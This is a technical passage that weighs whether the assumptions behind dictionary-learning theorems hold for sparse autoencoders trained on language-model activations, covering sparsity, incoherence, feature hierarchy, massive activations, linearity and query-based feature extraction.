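These dictionary sizes are not estimates of m, because researchers choose them before training. A dictionary can be smaller than m, and McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs miss some features that wider SAEs find. It can also be larger than m, because several entries can together represent one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case. In the middle layers of ten models, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Each SAE used 38 to 106 entries to reconstruct that one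 direction, and SAEs trained from different random starts used different entries.

### Sparsity

Most guarantees for dictionary learning need k to be below about √d, while the sum-of-squares method allows k to be a small constant fraction of m. L0 is an imperfect estimate of k because the people who train an SAE partly choose its L0. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* keep only the 50 or 100 largest entries for every token. McDougall and colleagues use a penalty that pulls the average L0 towards a target. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists SAEs with "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "large" (60–150) L0, and recommends medium for most tasks. For a model with d = 2560, such as Gemma 3 4B, √d is about 51, so whether L0 is below √d depends on which SAE we use.

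An L0 of 50 is 0.15% of a dictionary with 32,768 entries, and an L0 of 100 is 0.08% of one with 131,072. Both fractions are small, as the sum-of-squares theorem requires, but they are far larger than the 10⁻³¹ that its explicit bound required in the earlier example.

The evidence is mixed on whether k is higher or lower than L0. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, with 64 active entries, left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. If some of that unexplained variance comes from further active features, k is above 64.

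Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that counting nonzero coefficients overestimates k on synthetic data where the true k is known. They proposed a measure that divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one and adds a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A feature active at a tenth of the maximum strength then counts as a tenth of a feature. This measure tracked the true k up to about 20 and then levelled off. For the token embeddings of several small models, including BERT and GPT-2, it gave values within the range where it had tracked k reliably. Activations in the middle layers of BERT were less sparse than those in the first and last layers.

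Deng and colleagues also found that their measures can become less accurate when m is much larger than d, because the data start to look Gaussian.

### Incoherence

Many of the theorems require an incoherent dictionary. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reviews the Welch bounds, which limit how small the inner products between directions can be. In their simplest form, the average of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² over all pairs, including each direction paired with itself, is at least 1/d. For 16,384 directions in 2304 dimensions, this means the root-mean-square inner product between different directions is at least 0.0193. Random directions come close to this minimum, at 0.0208. An average therefore can't show that a dictionary is better spread out than a random one, and it is a poor measure of the largest inner products, which matter more for the theorems.

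Published measurements are mostly summaries of this kind. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a dictionary cosine similarity of at most 0.04 for four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. This figure is probably an average, because the largest cosine would be higher even if the directions were random. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of 32,768 entries, and the largest cosine among that many random directions would be about 0.09.

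The type of SAE also affects the result. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the inner products between the directions of standard SAEs are concentrated sharply around zero. The paper's own SAE selects entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. Its inner products are more spread out, and many clearly differ from zero. A standard SAE computes all its entries at once, so overlapping directions cause more errors, and training probably pushes them apart. Nearly perpendicular SAE directions are therefore weak evidence that the model's own features are nearly perpendicular.

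### How many features a linear readout allows

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) instead ask how many features a network could use if it had to read each one linearly. They give each feature a probe direction vᵢ in addition to its direction aᵢ. They require the inner product ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ to be within ε of the coefficient zᵢ for every feature and every set of k active features, with coefficients between −1 and 1.

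For a linear probe, a dimension of order k² log m is provably enough, and a dimension of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is provably necessary. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function after the probe does not help much. A fully nonlinear decoder needs a dimension of order only k log(m/k).

The first result uses each aᵢ as its own probe and keeps every inner product below ε/k, which limits the worst-case interference to ε. The lower bound uses the m×m table of inner products ⟨vᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which has rank at most d and entries close to 1 on its diagonal. If d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other feature. Some probe therefore responds to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and together they cause an error of more than ε in the reading.

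For fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with d, but it falls quickly as k increases. With d = 2304 and ε = 0.5, the construction allows about 9 million features when k = 3 and about 8,000 when k = 4. When k = 5, it allows only about 300, fewer than the 2,304 perpendicular directions in the space.

These figures cover the worst possible set of active features. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that for random directions and a fixed set of active features, a dimension of order k log m is enough with high probability. For 16,384 features in 2304 dimensions, with no noise and a 1% chance of failure, the bound allows k = 19 at the same ε. With 100 equally strong active features, about 270 inactive ones would have readouts above 0.5 in absolute value. So if k is about 100 in a layer like this, the strengths must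 vary a lot, the directions must be better arranged than random ones, or the network must tolerate many errors or use a nonlinear readout.

Linear readout does not require the feature directions to be incoherent. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ and add one long vector to each to get the feature directions. To get the probes, they add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to each cᵢ. If the added vectors are three times as long as the cᵢ, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9. The probes still work, given enough dimensions, because their dot products with the vector shared by the features are small. Feature directions have to be nearly perpendicular only if the feature and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1.

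The example by Garg and colleagues shows that features can far outnumber dimensions without being nearly orthogonal. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues from their number that the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet must be nearly orthogonal, but this does not follow even if every dictionary entry is a real feature. If the features shared a large component, they would violate the incoherence conditions of dictionary learning. Flattening needs only the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ to be independent, but the shared component would bring them closer to dependence, so errors in T would harm the recovery more.

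### Independence and similar weights

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports 114,762 parent-child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 entries. In one chain, "Food" is the parent of "Potatoes", which is the parent of "Hash browns / rosti". A kurtosis search on whitened data missed the parent in the earlier example of such a pair.

Hierarchy also makes the child's direction ambiguous. For any c ≥ 0,

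z_parent a_parent + z_child a_child = (z_parent + c z_child) a_parent + z_child (a_child − c a_parent).

If the coefficients are non-negative and the child is active only when the parent is, both sides have the same active features, and all the coefficients remain non-negative. We therefore can't use sparsity to determine which value of c is correct. Requiring the two coefficients to be uncorrelated would single out one value, but we have no independent reason to expect this in text.

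Dependent features may also have overlapping directions. Vompa cites work by Prieto and colleagues in which features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions because the resulting interference helps decoding. If so, the pairs with the largest cross terms in T would also be among the hardest to separate geometrically.

The features' weights probably differ greatly too. McDougall and colleagues measured how often SAE entries were active over about 51 million tokens, and found that most were rarely active, with a long tail of more frequent ones. The top of this range again depends partly on their choices, because they penalized frequent entries strongly enough to eliminate any active on more than 10% of tokens.

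Peng and colleagues suggest that activation probabilities might follow a power law. If the probability of the i-th most common of 16,384 features were proportional to 1/i and all were equally strong, the most common would have roughly 16,000 times the weight of the rarest. By the earlier formula, the rarest feature would have no peak of its own if its inner product with the most common one exceeded 0.003, and typical inner products in 2304 dimensions are about 0.02.

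Massive activations make the imbalance far worse. In GPT-2, the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer, about 25,000 times the average variance along the other directions. Weights scale with the square of the variance, so a search without whitening could find little besides this component.

We can deal with this direction before estimating T. Delisle and Tan remove the component along it from every activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and then add the component back. The linear model still holds for the remainder in d − 1 dimensions, but each feature direction loses its part along the removed direction. The Qwen Team instead discards activations with extremely large norms, which are most common at the first token. Leaving out only the first token reduced the share of variance in the first principal component from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but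 the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Whether there are stable features to recover

All of these conditions assume that the activations have one correct dictionary. Delisle and Tan cite a study in which Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from different random starts on the same Llama-3-8B activations, and only about 30% of the features matched. A broad feature in a small SAE also tends to split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. These findings could mean that SAE features are products of the training setup and that the language model has no fixed list of features.

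Peng and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with a fixed list. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k of the m features, with non-negative coefficients. They also assume that no set of 2k directions is close to linearly dependent, and that the text is rich enough that every set of k features occurs together, with coefficients that vary freely.

Under these assumptions, provably no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than k active features each. Any dictionary that describes them exactly with the same m and k must be the same dictionary, up to the order of its features. To describe them exactly, a dictionary with fewer than m directions must use at least 2k of them for some activation.

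They compare the idea to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk could save effort by inventing one word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, the new one and another meaning "no sidewalk".

The theorem does not require independent coefficients, and it has no limit like d²/2. But its richness condition is very demanding because it covers every combination of k features. The condition fails for any pair of parent and child features, since no text activates the child alone. The theorem also assumes no noise and provides no algorithm.

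A second theorem covers SAEs with too few entries (w < m). If such an SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature whose activation probability is larger, by a big enough constant factor, than the sum of the activation probabilities of all features except the w most common. The theorem requires that exactly k features are active at a time and that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other.

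The guarantee can be weak if feature probabilities fall quickly. When the i-th most common feature has probability proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of √w features for an SAE with w entries, or about 360 for 131,072 entries, ignoring constants. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share of the features. A third theorem covers parent features with two children each, but it guarantees only that the SAE identifies when each feature is active, because the features' directions are ambiguous.

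These theorems predict that larger SAEs will keep many of the features in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. Gemini-embedding-2 has 3,072 dimensions and llama-embed-nemotron-8b has 4,096.

- **Size.** About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-entry Gemini SAE, and 69% in the Nemotron one, had a match in every larger SAE.
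- **Training data.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across 16,384-entry SAEs trained on different sets of text. For principal components the figure was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.
- **Hierarchy.** The SAEs recovered parents and children best, on average, at the two largest sizes. They tested this on word prefixes, places and biological species.

For words starting with "a", the parent feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest, so some splitting may result from setting L0 (the number of active entries) too low.

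Peng and colleagues suggest that smaller SAEs mix features to save entries. For example, one direction in a 2,048-entry SAE was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" prefix direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. Such mixtures overlap because they share a parent. Among the directions for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the SAE with about 32,000 entries to 0.008 in the largest one. But Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's entries as stand-ins for the true features, so these comparisons can't show that those entries are free of mixtures.

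The matches are far too common to be chance, but two directions counted as matching if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of 45°. Shared biases of SAE training could also produce matches. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the coefficients in an SAE for GPT-2. This raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across random starts from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. So agreement between SAEs depends on the training objective as well as the model.

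The matches across training data are also the best evidence here that there are more features (m) than dimensions (d). Each pair of SAEs has about 4,300 to 9,700 matching directions, compared with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. However, recurring mixtures of features could inflate the count, and Peng and colleagues have not yet repeated the tests on the layer-by-layer activations that most SAE research uses.

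### Linearity

Some features may need more than one direction. Vompa cites Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week along a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that they represent numbers along a helix. Vompa argues that a single day such as Monday is still a separate point that a linear readout can pick out. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary features produce such curves when their activations are correlated. They reproduced the curves for dates and colours from small sets of SAE features.

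Fourth-order statistics would have difficulty with these curves under either interpretation. Suppose the seven days are equally likely and equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and one of them is present on 1% of tokens. The projection onto any direction in the plane of the circle then has variance 0.005, fourth moment 0.00375 and excess kurtosis 147. As with the pentagon, a kurtosis search would find the plane easily but could not locate the directions within it, because the kurtosis is the same in all of them.

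The unexplained variance is another reason to doubt the linear model. It looks small in standard scores because an SAE that reconstructs the first principal component well already explains most of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. Removing the component before training reduced this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. At least some of the error therefore comes from the training method.

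The rest could be weak or rare features, structure that no sum of sparse features describes, or noise. Only independent Gaussian noise is certain to drop out of T, so the distinction matters. Delisle and Tan cite another finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activation predicts much of the SAE error. Much of that error is therefore probably not independent noise.

### The conditions side by side

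The requirements in the table use d = 2304 where they depend on d.

| Condition | Requirement | Estimate | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | At most 2.66 million for flattening | Probably more than d; public dictionaries have up to about 1 million entries | Moderate evidence for m > d in two embedding models; no reliable upper bound |
| Sparsity | k below about 48 for most dictionary learning; a small constant fraction of m for sum-of-squares | L0 of 10 to 150, or about 0.1% of the dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* | Weak, because researchers choose L0 |
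| Incoherence | Every inner product small | Cosines of at most 0.04, probably an average | Weak, because it depends on the type of SAE and omits the largest overlaps |
| Independence | No cross terms at order four for T; limited co-occurrence for dictionary learning | 114,762 parent-child pairs among 131,072 entries | Strong evidence that independence fails; the size of the cross terms is unknown |
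| Similar weights | Equal or nearly equal for most kurtosis-search theorems | Long-tailed activation frequencies; up to 99.9% of variance in one direction | Strong evidence that weights differ; the weights themselves are unknown |
| Linearity | x = Az plus Gaussian noise | 12% to 33% of variance outside the first principal component unexplained with 64 active entries | Direct measurements, but of unknown cause |

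### Querying a function instead of sampling activations

Several of these conditions are needed only because the methods work from a sample of activations. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies an algorithm that can choose its own inputs. It has access to a function of the form

f(x) = σ₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + σₘ(⟨vₘ, x⟩),

where each σᵢ is an unknown response to the input's component along an unknown direction vᵢ. The algorithm can submit any x and receives f(x) with a small error.

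The algorithm uses the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves. A function that varies only along vᵢ consists of waves in that direction, so its Fourier transform lies on the line through the origin along vᵢ. The transform of f lies on m such lines. The algorithm first multiplies f by a wide Gaussian to make the transform well defined. It then estimates how much of the transform lies in each region of space, discards regions with almost none, and subdivides the rest until it has located the lines.

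Liu proves that this finds every direction with a clearly nonlinear response, up to sign, and that the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, m and the other parameters. The inputs can have any distribution, so sparsity and independence are not required. The directions can overlap heavily as long as no two are almost the same, and m can exceed d². The method also works for three directions in a plane or a regular pentagon.

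In exchange, the responses must be nonlinear, because linear responses add up to a single linear function, which does not determine the separate directions. Their slopes must also stay below a fixed limit. Without this limit, the responses could be fourth powers, making f(x) equal to T(x, x, x, x), which does not always determine the directions. A response within the limit can still look like a fourth power near the origin, so the algorithm may have to query points far from any activation the network produces.

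The strongest new assumption is that f is almost exactly a sum of responses to single directions. One output of a standard layer of neurons has this form, but applying the algorithm to it would return the neurons' input weights, which anyone with access to the model already has. Because a single neuron often responds to several features, finding the features themselves would require a function that responds to each one separately. Even then, the vᵢ would be the directions along which that function reads the features, and Garg and colleagues show that these can be almost perpendicular to the feature directions aᵢ.
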